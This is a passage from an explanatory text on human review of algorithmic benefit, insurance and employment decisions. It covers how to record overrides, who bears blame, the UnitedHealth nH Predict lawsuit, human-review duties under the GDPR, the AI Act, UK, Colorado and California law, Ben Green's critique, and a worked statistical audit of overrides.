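| Times on 14 May | File opened 10:05, first decision 10:19, output shown 10:20, call 10:31, final decision 10:42, approval 14:10 |

The agency has to save the inputs as they stood that morning. If it kept only the corrected wages, the model might now give her a risk of 30%, and the auditor would see an ordinary grant with no sign of a reviewer's override. Staff should therefore add corrections as new entries instead of replacing old ones. The national kidney data keep only a hospital's latest answer to an offer, so any earlier answers are lost.

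An auditor can compare the two decisions to see whether the output changed the reviewer's mind. If a reviewer first writes "grant", then sees the 62% and writes "refuse" without any new fact, the auditor has good reason to suspect that the reviewer deferred to the output. The times also help, because a reviewer who spent twenty seconds on a thirty-page file can't have read it.

Even a full record can't show whether a reviewer read the documents they opened, and the reasons they wrote down may not be the real ones. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed experiments in which people gave plausible but mistaken accounts of what had influenced them. The most useful entries are those a colleague can check without trusting the reviewer, such as a letter or the name of the person who answered a phone call.

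### "Professional judgement" as the only reason

Suppose the reviewer had written only "professional judgement" under both "ground" and "private information". The decision would be just as correct, but the auditor couldn't tell whether the reviewer had found the letter, thought the 50% threshold too harsh, or felt sorry for the applicant. The first calls for correcting the wage data, the second for reconsidering the threshold, and the third for talking to the reviewer.

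The loss is greater across many cases. In the earlier example, half of the agency's 800 overrides rested on documents and helped, while the other half rested on impressions and did harm. If all 800 carry the same two words, an auditor cannot tell the two halves apart. The agency might then abolish overrides and lose the ones that helped.

Some experts will object, often correctly, that part of their skill is hard to put into words. But they can usually describe what they noticed, even if they can't explain why it matters. A later reader can check an entry like "The applicant could not name her employer" and compare it with other cases, which isn't possible with "professional judgement". An agency could accept a specific observation like this without demanding proof.

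Asking experts to explain their overrides doesn't ensure that their reasons are good. The federal probation officers justified overrides with factors the tool had already counted. But researchers could discover this double counting only because the officers had written their reasons down.

### Recording agreement as well as departure

Many systems require an explanation only when someone departs from the rule, which gives busy staff a reason to comply. If an override takes ten minutes of paperwork and agreement takes one click, a reviewer with a long queue will be tempted to let a doubtful refusal stand, and the applicant may be wrongly turned down.

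Recording only departures from the rule also leaves a gap in the evidence. If a second reviewer opens a similar letter, ignores it and accepts the refusal, the log would contain nothing about the case, although the reviewer made a worse mistake than most of those in the log. An organisation also needs records of agreement to calculate almost any useful statistic about its overrides.

One remedy is to use a form of the same length whether the reviewer follows the rule or overrides it. The software can fill in the version, inputs, output, documents opened and times. The reviewer then adds a provisional decision, a final decision and the fact that mattered most. If this takes two minutes, it will take the agency about 333 hours a year for 10,000 applications, or 17 hours per reviewer. A ten-minute form required only for overrides would take about 133 hours for 800 overrides, which is 200 hours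 less.

Reviewers may start pasting the same sentence into every form. The agency could reduce this by asking for a fuller explanation in a small random sample of cases, which the software selects before the reviewer decides. Reviewers would then be equally likely to face the extra work whether they followed the rule or overrode it. If overrides also need a supervisor's signature, however, following the rule will still be somewhat easier.

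### Who answers for what

At least four parties shape an override: the person who decides the case, the employer who sets that person's targets, the body that adopts the rule, and the developer who builds it. The table shows how their duties apply in a version of the cleaner's case in which she is wrongly refused.

| Party | Main duties | At fault if |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Read the file, act on the evidence, record the real reason | The letter was in the file and the reviewer ignored it |
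| Employer | Provide time, training and access to facts; set fair targets | Reviewers had four minutes per file, or lost pay for overriding |
| Adopting body | Choose the rule's purpose and threshold, test it, say what reviewers may waive | It chose the 50% threshold without checking how many people it would wrongly refuse |
| Developer | Build the model competently, disclose its limits, announce changes | It knew that the model counted ended jobs as current and told nobody |

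More than one party can be at fault for the same refusal. A reviewer who had four minutes may still have been careless, and a developer's warning may have reached the adopting body but not the reviewers. The record helps divide the blame because the recorded times show how long the reviewer had, and the version and threshold show which choices others had already made.

Employers can take away an expert's freedom to disagree without changing any written permission. The Mondaq commentary describes one reviewer who may technically reject an output but must clear several hundred items by the end of the day, and another who has the time and support to disagree. Both have the same authority on paper. An employer should therefore keep its targets, bonus rules and disciplinary decisions with the override log, because a later reader can't judge the reviewers' choices without them.

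### The nearest person and the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people tend to blame the human operator closest to an automated system, even when that person had limited control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, she writes, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the system and the organisations behind it.

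She starts from the fact that designers, managers, operators and machines share control of a complex system. Law and public opinion are slower to change and still treat one person as being in charge. The operator is the easiest to identify, particularly if a manual requires the operator to step in when something goes wrong. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a control-room light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Operators took this to mean that the valve was shut, and they received much of the blame.

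A few accidents can show that this happens but not how often. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad and colleagues, 2020) provides experimental support. Participants were asked about imaginary crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car. If only one made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the person or the machine. If both did, they blamed the machine less than the person.

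The power to override can leave a benefits reviewer blamed for a decision they had little chance to correct. After a wrongful refusal, the agency can say that a qualified person could have changed the result, even if that person had four minutes and never saw the letter. This concern is much weaker for someone like a bail judge, who has real authority and a report to read before deciding.

The best reply to Elish is that people harmed by a bad decision need somebody to answer for it. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum describes how responsibility disappears when many people contribute to a computer system, and how easily they can then blame the computer. An applicant told only that "the system" refused her has nobody to show her letter to, whereas a named reviewer can explain the refusal, look at the letter and reverse the decision.

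Elish's and Nissenbaum's views can be partly reconciled, because the person who has to explain a decision need not take all the blame or pay for the harm. The agency could name the reviewer as the person to contact, accept financial responsibility itself, and recover money from the developer if the model was defective. It should also name the manager who set the targets and the official who approved the threshold, so that the reviewer is not the only person named on the record.

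A 2018 accident in Arizona, in which a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian, shows why both arguments matter. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone and criticised the company's safety management. Prosecutors decided they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber and charged only the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

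### How fear of blame changes decisions

Fear of blame can make experts override too little or too much, because it pushes them towards the harsher decision, whose mistakes are harder to see. At the benefits agency, an auditor may discover that a reviewer paid somebody who didn't qualify, but a wrongly refused applicant usually goes away. A cautious reviewer will therefore let refusals stand. In Ontario's correctional system, the same caution probably led assessors to override more, by raising people's risk levels.

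The earlier break-even formula shows how large the effect could be. Let B be the blame that a reviewer expects for a wrongful grant, and b the blame for leaving a wrongful refusal in place. A reviewer who cared only about blame would override a refusal when

q > B / (B + b)

where q is the chance that the refusal is wrong. If B is nine times b, this threshold is 90%, compared with 25% for an agency that considers wrongful refusals three times as bad as wrongful grants. A reviewer who is 60% sure that a refusal is wrong should override it by the agency's standard, but would be safer doing nothing. Real reviewers also care about applicants, so most would act somewhere between the two thresholds.

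Blaming reviewers only when a decision turns out badly can punish a sound override that had an unlucky result. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a review of psychological experiments, found that people think more carefully when they know in advance that they will have to explain their reasoning to an audience whose opinion they don't know. When they know the audience's opinion, they tend to move towards it. The agency should therefore judge reviewers on the evidence they had at the time, and supervisors should not hint at which answer they prefer. The agency should also examine a sample of the refusals that reviewers left in place.

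### Mock jurors and AI advice

Experiments suggest that professionals have some reason to worry about rejecting a machine's advice. For *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues gave more than 1,300 American adults a description of a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. They varied whether the radiologist had used AI and what the AI had found.

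| | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| AI found it | 73% | 79% |

Rejecting a correct warning made the radiologist look considerably worse, and making the same mistake as the AI gave little or no protection. A radiologist worried about this might accept doubtful warnings and order unnecessary tests. The effect was weaker when participants learned how often the AI raised false alarms, so recording a tool's error rates may help an organisation protect staff who have good reasons to disagree with the tool.

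The order of work may also affect whether jurors side against an expert. In a follow-up by the same group, *Radiologist–AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* (2026), about three quarters of participants sided against a radiologist who had read a scan only once, with the AI's result already available, compared with just over half when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result. This gives experts a selfish reason to record a first decision, although looking more careful to a juror does not mean they are more accurate.

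An earlier experiment complicates the idea that following advice is always safer. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, participants judged the doctor more reasonable for accepting its advice. When it had recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice and giving the standard dose did not similarly improve their judgment of the doctor. Participants seemed to consider both standard medical practice and agreement with the AI.

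In all three experiments, people read short descriptions of cases that had already ended badly. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the evidence, so the percentages are a poor forecast of verdicts, but they are better evidence of what professionals might reasonably fear.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth Group, an American health insurer, concerns staff who were formally free to depart from a prediction but were allegedly pressured to follow it. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, private versions of the public insurance for older Americans. Its subsidiary naviHealth reviews how long members need to stay in skilled nursing facilities after leaving hospital. A tool called nH Predict estimates the length of each stay from the experience of similar patients.

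Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man in Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, a commentary critical of insurers, UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. UnitedHealth accepts that it did not cover his later care, and the dispute is about how it made that decision.

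Lokken's estate and other plaintiffs allege that nH Predict in effect made such decisions. They claim in their *Complaint* (2023) and *Amended Complaint* (2024) that the company set targets to keep stays within 1% of the days the tool projected, and that it disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated, regardless of whether a patient needed more care. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. The target would leave almost no room for judgement if it applied to every stay, but a care coordinator would have more freedom if it applied to an average over many patients, because longer and shorter stays could cancel out.

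In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, UnitedHealth Group denies the allegation about targets and discipline. According to the company's account in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 physicians, called medical directors. The company maintains that only these physicians deny coverage, that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient, and that they do not rely on nH Predict.

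Even if that account is accurate, the tool could affect denials indirectly. UnitedHealth says coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review a patient's stay, though they remain responsible for the schedule. At each review, they either approve more care or refer the case to a physician. A coordinator under pressure to match the projection could review a patient earlier, or refer a case they would otherwise have approved. The physician might then judge that case independently, but would see more cases that could be denied. Nobody has yet proved that this happened.

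The most widely quoted figure in the case is a "90% error rate". According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, it comes from the plaintiffs' claim that UnitedHealth reversed about 90% of the denials that patients appealed, while only about 0.2% of patients appealed. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so we can learn little from the figure about the error rate among all denials. The figure would still be worrying, because some patients who didn't appeal probably had strong cases too.

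The court also cited a 2024 US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using the reviewing organisation naviHealth and the tool nH Predict in 2019. Because the company introduced both at the same time, the increase doesn't show which of them caused it.

So far the court has ruled on which claims may proceed and what evidence the company must produce. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealthcare AI Lawsuit Can Proceed, Federal Judge Rules* (2025) lists unjust enrichment, insurance bad faith, negligence and unfair insurance practices among the dismissed counts. The two surviving claims, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith, concern UnitedHealth's written promise that clinical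 staff and physicians would make the decisions. The company could therefore win by showing that physicians really made every denial, and the court would not have to decide whether pressure on the coordinators was acceptable.

The evidence on that pressure may soon be clearer. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) requires UnitedHealth to produce evaluation, pay and disciplinary documents going back to November 2017 for care coordinators and medical directors who recommend care after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth must also produce documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, but not the source code. The magistrate judge deferred the question of whether nH Predict determines coverage. A record of each coordinator's own estimate before seeing the projection, and of the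 reason for each referral, would help answer that question.

By late September 2026 the court had not certified the case as a class action, which would let the plaintiffs represent other members whose coverage the company denied. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), from May, set a deadline of 31 December for the plaintiffs to request certification and gave around 6 December 2027 as the expected date for the case to be ready for trial. Those dates may change, because at a hearing on 1 September the magistrate judge moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October and asked both sides to propose extensions to the other deadlines (*Scheduling Order*, 2026).

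## Meeting legal requirements for human review

An organisation may need a person in an automated process for two different legal reasons. Under some laws, a decision in which a person takes a real part doesn't count as automated, so most of the duties on automated decisions don't apply. Under others, the duties apply even if a person decides every case, and one of them is to offer human review to people who ask for it. A benefits agency that confuses the two could employ reviewers and still break the law.

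None of the laws described here sets a minimum time per case or a minimum override rate. Courts and regulators have to judge whether the reviewer was able to change the result and seriously considered doing so.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 22 covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that affect someone legally or in a similarly significant way, such as refusing a benefit or a loan. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with that person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. The conditions are tighter for sensitive data such as health records.

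If a person is meaningfully involved before the decision, Article 22 does not apply. If the decision is solely automated and relies on a contract or consent, the affected person has the right to obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result after the decision. If a national law authorises the decision, that law must provide the safeguards.

Article 22 doesn't describe the reviewer, but *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* (2018), issued by the EU's data-protection authorities, does. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A token gesture does not count. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in 2023, after Uber had shut drivers out of its app for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the decisions, but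 the court found that the company had not shown that their involvement was more than symbolic.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union extended Article 22 to some scores that other organisations act on. A lender had refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the applicant a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise applicants would be poorly protected, because the lender usually can't explain the score and the credit agency would have no duty to.

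The Court did not specify how much reliance on a score is enough. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time, so the judgment gives little guidance about a lender that departs from the score in, say, a fifth of cases. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making the contract exception in Article 22 easier to use, but this is separate from the 2026 amendment to the AI Act.

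### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

The AI Act's oversight rules cover high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. A system that profiles people for this purpose is high-risk even if a person makes the final decision.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it while it is in use. These overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output in a particular case. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

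Neither article generally requires a person to approve each decision before it takes effect. An agency could have staff monitor a system and step in when something looks wrong. Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them. According to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the Act's listed high-risk uses, which include benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems that come under EU product legislation. Systems already in use may have longer, because the Act has separate transitional rules for them. As of December 2026, neither article binds a benefits agency, but Article 22 of the GDPR does.

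### The United Kingdom

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in that version with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. The new articles cover the same sort of significant decision, but now define a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling.

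The UK is more permissive than the EU about solely automated decisions. An organisation may generally make them if it tells people about them and lets people respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The older restrictions still apply mainly to decisions using sensitive data, for which the organisation needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contract or legal authority.

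The Act doesn't set qualifications for the reviewer, though ministers may make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, says in its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* that reviewers should weigh up and interpret each recommendation rather than apply it routinely. They should also consider all the available data and any additional factors, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. The regulator wrote this guidance before the Act and has had it under review since, so organisations should check for a later version before relying on the wording.

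### Colorado's law and its rules

In May 2026, Colorado repealed its first AI law before it took effect and replaced it with a narrower one. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027 about education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care, and essential government services and public benefits. It covers tools whose output is a non-trivial factor in such a decision and affects the result.

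Lawyers at Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner conclude in *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) that the law has no general exception for human review. If a tool's score still matters to the result, all the duties apply, even when a person reads every output and makes the decision.

The organisation has 30 days after an unfavourable decision to explain it and the tool's part in it. The affected person can then ask for "meaningful human review", which the organisation must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The law defines such review more fully than any of the European laws do. The reviewer must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, be trained for the task, consider the relevant primary evidence available, and not default to the system's output. The reviewer must also know the tool's intended use and limitations, what kinds of data it uses, and the main factors behind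 the output.

Colorado's Department of Law published draft rules in August 2026 and revised them in October. According to Duane Morris (2026), the August draft called for a reviewer who had not made the original decision and did not work under the person who had, where feasible. The October draft, summarised in Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), would give organisations 45 days to complete a review, protect reviewers from pressure and retaliation, and prohibit using another automated decision tool for the review. An outside reviewer could qualify if the contract kept the organisation from influencing individual decisions.

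That draft also lists factors for deciding whether a review is commercially reasonable, including the harm, whether it can be undone, the cost, and the size of the organisation. It presumes that review is reasonable after a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need such as food or shelter. This presumption could be hard to apply to a refused benefit. The refusal looks reversible because the agency can pay the money later, but a later payment doesn't undo a month without enough food.

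The department adopted final rules around 20 November. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* reports that the rules specify when a company may decline to provide human review, so they may differ from the October draft on this point. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), the state still had to get a formal opinion from the Attorney General and file the rules, which become final 20 days after publication.

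### Limits on enforcement in Colorado

Only the Attorney General can enforce the law. The AI company xAI sued over the original law, and the US Justice Department joined the case in April 2026. On 27 April, with the parties' agreement, a federal court barred the Attorney General from beginning investigations or other enforcement over violations that occur up to 14 days after it rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would suspend the law during the case. The order covers both the original law and its replacement.

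xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to make that request, which puts the deadline at about 18 December. Moore & Van Allen caution that it may not file at all, and it is less clear when the restriction would end in that case. Legal 500 describes the order as depending on when a violation occurs. If so, the Attorney General may never be able to act on a review that a company handles badly in January, even if the court later upholds the law. The order doesn't suspend the law itself, and companies still have to comply from 1 January.

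Enforcement is likely to start gently. Until 2030, the Attorney General must usually give a company 60 days to fix a fixable violation, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The department has also said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects that such a statement doesn't bind the department and gives businesses nothing definite to plan around (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

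### California's two laws

California's rules on automated decision-making technology, issued under its consumer privacy law, cover significant decisions about financial services, housing, education, employment and health care. They apply only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Businesses already using such technology must comply by 1 January 2027.

Unlike in Colorado, a qualified reviewer can therefore exempt a tool from these rules. According to Taft, Stettinius & Hollister's *Reminder* (2026), the reviewer must know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision. The reviewer must meet all these conditions before the decision is made. If the reviewer does not meet them, the business must notify people in advance, explain the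 technology on request and usually let them opt out. It need not offer the opt-out if it lets them appeal to a qualified person afterwards.

Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that the rules apply only to businesses covered by the privacy law. Those are mostly for-profit companies that are above a certain size or have a lot of personal data, so the rules don't apply to a public benefits agency.

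The second law, SB 947, does apply to public employers. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers decisions to discipline or dismiss employees, but it doesn't cover independent contractors. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If it relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the output using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. According to the National Law Review, the employer may not use an output that the reviewer can't corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

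This duty is stronger than most of the others because it requires evidence supporting the machine's answer, not just a chance to reject it. It says less about the reviewer's training. Its main weakness is that it doesn't define "primarily relies". Crowell & Moring's *California’s “No Robo Bosses Act” Is Now Law* (2026) expects most early disputes to be about that phrase. Once someone shows that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer has to prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, although courts can also award punitive damages. A union agreement can waive the law if it provides certain protections instead.

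### Two hundred refusals a day

Suppose the benefits agency has one reviewer approve 200 refusals a day before it sends the letters, which allows 126 seconds for each in a seven-hour day. The reviewer has had training and may change any refusal. The screen shows the risk score and a few recorded facts. The full file is one click away, but the reviewer rarely opens it and changes about two refusals a day. If 15% of the rule's refusals are wrong, 30 of the 200 are mistakes, and the agency still sends at least 28 of them.

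| Law | Does it cover these refusals? | Is the approval enough? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes | Probably not, so the refusals would count as solely automated |
| AI Act | Yes, from December 2027 at the earliest | Perhaps for Article 14, doubtful for Article 26 |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Yes | Probably not, but the agency may have other lawful options |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Probably not, if the agency is public | No, because people can ask for a review afterwards |
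| California's technology rules | No, but they would cover a large lender with the same process | Probably not for the lender |
| California SB 947 | No, because these aren't employment decisions | Not applicable |

The average speed is strong but not conclusive evidence against the agency. If 150 of the refusals are for people who plainly haven't lived in the country for twelve months, checking each date might take 30 seconds, which would leave nearly seven minutes for each of the other 50. A court could accept that as a real review of those 50 cases if the reviewer used the time to read the files. To show this, the agency would need records for each case, not just a daily total.

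The low number of changes is ambiguous too, because a reviewer who carefully checks an excellent rule would also change very little. None of these laws requires reviewers to be accurate, so a reviewer who reads and thinks about every file might qualify even if they miss most of the mistakes, while one who guesses well without reading probably wouldn't.

If the refusals are solely automated, the GDPR forbids them unless an exception applies. A public agency would normally need a law that authorises automated refusals and protects applicants. Without such a law, even correct refusals would be unlawful. If the agency buys its risk score from a company, SCHUFA suggests that the company may also be making an automated decision, because the reviewer follows the score 99% of the time. It is less certain that this reasoning applies when the agency calculates the score itself, because the Court was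 concerned that, with two organisations involved, neither would be held responsible.

In the UK, the agency could accept that its refusals are automated and offer the required safeguards. But benefit files often contain health information, and if the rule uses that information, the stricter conditions for sensitive data apply.

The software probably gives the reviewer the power to reverse a refusal, as Article 14 of the AI Act requires. Article 26 is harder to satisfy because it also requires "necessary support". A natural reading of this includes enough time, but the text doesn't mention workload, and the duty has not yet applied to anybody.

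Colorado's law lists public benefits, but the department's October letter says that the law does not apply to state and local governments. A private contractor that makes benefit decisions might still be covered. Under the October draft, whoever makes the decision is responsible, so the contractor's responsibility could depend on whether it or the agency formally refuses the claim. The draft would also presume that a score influenced the decision if the reviewer saw it and reached a matching result. A company could rebut this presumption by showing, for example, that the reviewer had independently analysed substantial primary evidence, but this reviewer hasn't done so.

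The California lender's reviewer would have the authority and could probably interpret the score. But two minutes with a summary may not count as analysing the other relevant information, in which case the lender would have to offer an opt-out or a proper appeal. If the agency were in California and dismissed a slow reviewer mainly because of a productivity score, SB 947 would protect the reviewer but not the applicants.

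The agency could fix the process by giving each refusal 20 minutes, which would take about 67 hours a day and require ten reviewers instead of one. Where the law allows, it could instead let the rule decide and review cases on request. If one refused applicant in twenty asked, one person could review the ten files a day, spending half an hour on each. The second option is much cheaper, but it doesn't help people who don't understand the letter or have given up.

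### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks such requirements are misguided. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some are meant to make oversight meaningful through training or explanations.

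He first draws on research like that on automation bias and harmful overrides to argue that people mostly can't do what these policies ask of them, even when they receive explanations. He then argues that the policies make matters worse by giving faulty systems undeserved legitimacy. An agency can adopt a tool it would never trust to work unsupervised, because a person will supposedly catch the errors. The vendor can describe the tool as merely advisory, and the reviewer must answer for results that others largely determined.

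In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score in sentencing even though the company kept its method secret. The court required written warnings about the score's limitations and relied on judges to use their discretion, but it had no evidence that judges who read such warnings would discount the score by the right amount.

Green proposes to move the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and produce evidence that any planned human oversight would work. The public could then examine the justification, and the agency could proceed only with a democratic body's approval. The benefits agency would therefore have to test its reviewer on refusals known to be wrong before introducing the process. If the reviewer caught 2 in 30, the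 agency could no longer present the reviewer's approvals as a safeguard. It would have to change the process or argue openly that the rule is good enough without them.

His objection is strongest against laws that exempt an organisation from other duties if it adds a reviewer. California's technology rules give a lender a financial reason to employ someone who barely meets the test, and Article 22 creates a similar incentive. The objection is weaker against Colorado's law, because a company there gains little by adding a token reviewer.

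### Replies to Green

The evidence that people fail at oversight is strong but not uniform. The hotline workers in Allegheny County noticed many faulty scores, and a minority of bail judges did better than their tool. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) describes what an overseer needs: the power to change the outcome, enough understanding of the situation, control over their own actions, and the right intentions. On this view, the reviewer with 126 seconds fails because of conditions the agency chose, and the law could do more to regulate them. The laws above deal fairly well with power and information but mostly ignore fatigue, targets and workload. Colorado's draft protection against pressure on reviewers is a partial exception.

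For many kinds of decision, nobody has shown that better conditions would be enough, as Green could point out. That is a reason to require evidence about a particular process, as his own proposal does, rather than to assume that all oversight fails.

In *Humans in the Loop*, Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price (2023) list roles for people in these systems beyond correcting errors, such as treating the affected person with dignity, slowing a process down, or being someone to hold accountable. They criticise lawmakers for adding a person without deciding which role that person should play. A reviewer who meets an applicant and explains a refusal may be worth having even if the refusals become no more accurate. The agency in the example can't use this argument, because its reviewer never speaks to anyone.

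In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, Johann Laux (2023) accepts that overseers are often unreliable and concludes that institutions should be designed to distrust them. Under his proposal, overseers would have to justify their decisions, and other people would check their work. His position is close to Green's, but he keeps the individual overseer and adds scrutiny.

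Green's alternative also has problems. Public approval takes time, and a council or legislature may understand the system less well than the reviewer does. Approval can also legitimise a bad system, perhaps more effectively than a reviewer's signature does. And however good the initial evidence, someone like the cleaner with an outdated wage record will still need a person who can look at her letter. Green's proposal leaves room for that kind of review.

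Article 27 of the EU AI Act will require public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it, and to describe their arrangements for human oversight. They will have to notify the regulator of the results, but they won't have to show that the oversight works or obtain the public's approval.

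## Measuring whether overrides help

The override rate is easy to measure, but it doesn't show whether overrides help. At the invented benefits agency, reviewers override 8% of decisions. Accuracy would rise from 85% to 93% if all those overrides were right, and fall to 77% if they were all wrong. A low rate may reflect a good rule or inattentive reviewers, and a high rate may reflect a bad rule or overconfident reviewers.

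Changes in the override rate are just as ambiguous. If reviewers override half as often after a model update, the model may be making fewer mistakes, or the reviewers may have stopped looking for them. The agency needs to know whether the hit rate is above the break-even rate.

### Deciding what counts as a mistake

Before anyone looks at the results, the agency should write down what makes a refusal wrong and how bad each kind of error is. Otherwise, managers can pick the definition that favors their view of overrides, from counting every hardship case as a success to counting only cases that meet strict eligibility. Whether a hit rate of 40% is good enough also depends on how bad each kind of error is, so anyone who decides that after seeing the hit rate is in effect choosing the conclusion.

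The agency could judge overrides against experts' opinions of the right answer or against what happened later. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a paper on assessing decisions, finds problems with both. The first method requires a list of correct choices, which is often impractical to compile. Outcomes are a poor measure of a decision's quality because they don't reflect what the decision-maker believed and wanted at the time. Relying on them is defensible only under strong assumptions, such as that the person had enough information to learn the true probabilities.

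For each override, the agency should ask whether the applicant qualified and, separately, whether the reviewer's decision was reasonable on the evidence available that day. If an employer lied on the phone about when a job ended, the override was a mistake, but the reviewer may have done nothing wrong. The hit rate depends only on whether applicants qualified, so it is useful for evaluating the policy of allowing overrides but is a poor basis for disciplining a reviewer over a single case.

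### Auditing 100 overrides

The agency could run its audit as follows:

1. Software randomly picks 100 of the year's 800 overrides, along with 100 refusals that reviewers left in place and 100 grants.
2. Staff remove the rule's output and the reviewer's decision from each file, but leave all the evidence.
3. Two panel members separately decide whether each applicant qualified, and a third settles any disagreement.
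4. The agency compares the panel's answers with the rule's.

The extra 200 files help hide from the panel which cases were overrides. If the panel received only overrides, its members would know that the rule had refused every applicant and that a colleague had disagreed. The blinding is still imperfect, because a letter and a note of a phone call in a file suggest that a reviewer was looking for a reason to override.

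Suppose the panel finds that the rule was wrong in 40 of the 100 overrides. Another random sample would give a slightly different number, so the agency should calculate a margin of error. For a hit rate q in a sample of n overrides, the usual 95% margin is

margin = 1.96 × √(q(1 − q) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100) ≈ 0.10

The hit rate is therefore probably between about 30% and 50%. If a wrongful refusal is three times as bad as a wrongful grant, the break-even rate is 25%, so the overrides reduce harm across this whole range. Counting the harm of one wrongful grant as 1, the 800 overrides would reduce total harm by 160 at a hit rate of 30% and by 800 at 50%. If the two errors are equally bad, the overrides reduce harm only if their hit rate is above 50%. The audit doesn't show that it is, and the overrides probably make the agency less accurate.

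The panel will make mistakes too. If it misjudges 10% of files, whichever answer is correct, then

measured hit rate = 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q)

and a measured rate of 40% corresponds to a true rate of 37.5%. Errors like these pull the measured rate towards one half, so they flatter poor overrides. A measured rate of 28% would look just good enough, but the true rate would be 22.5%, which is below break-even.

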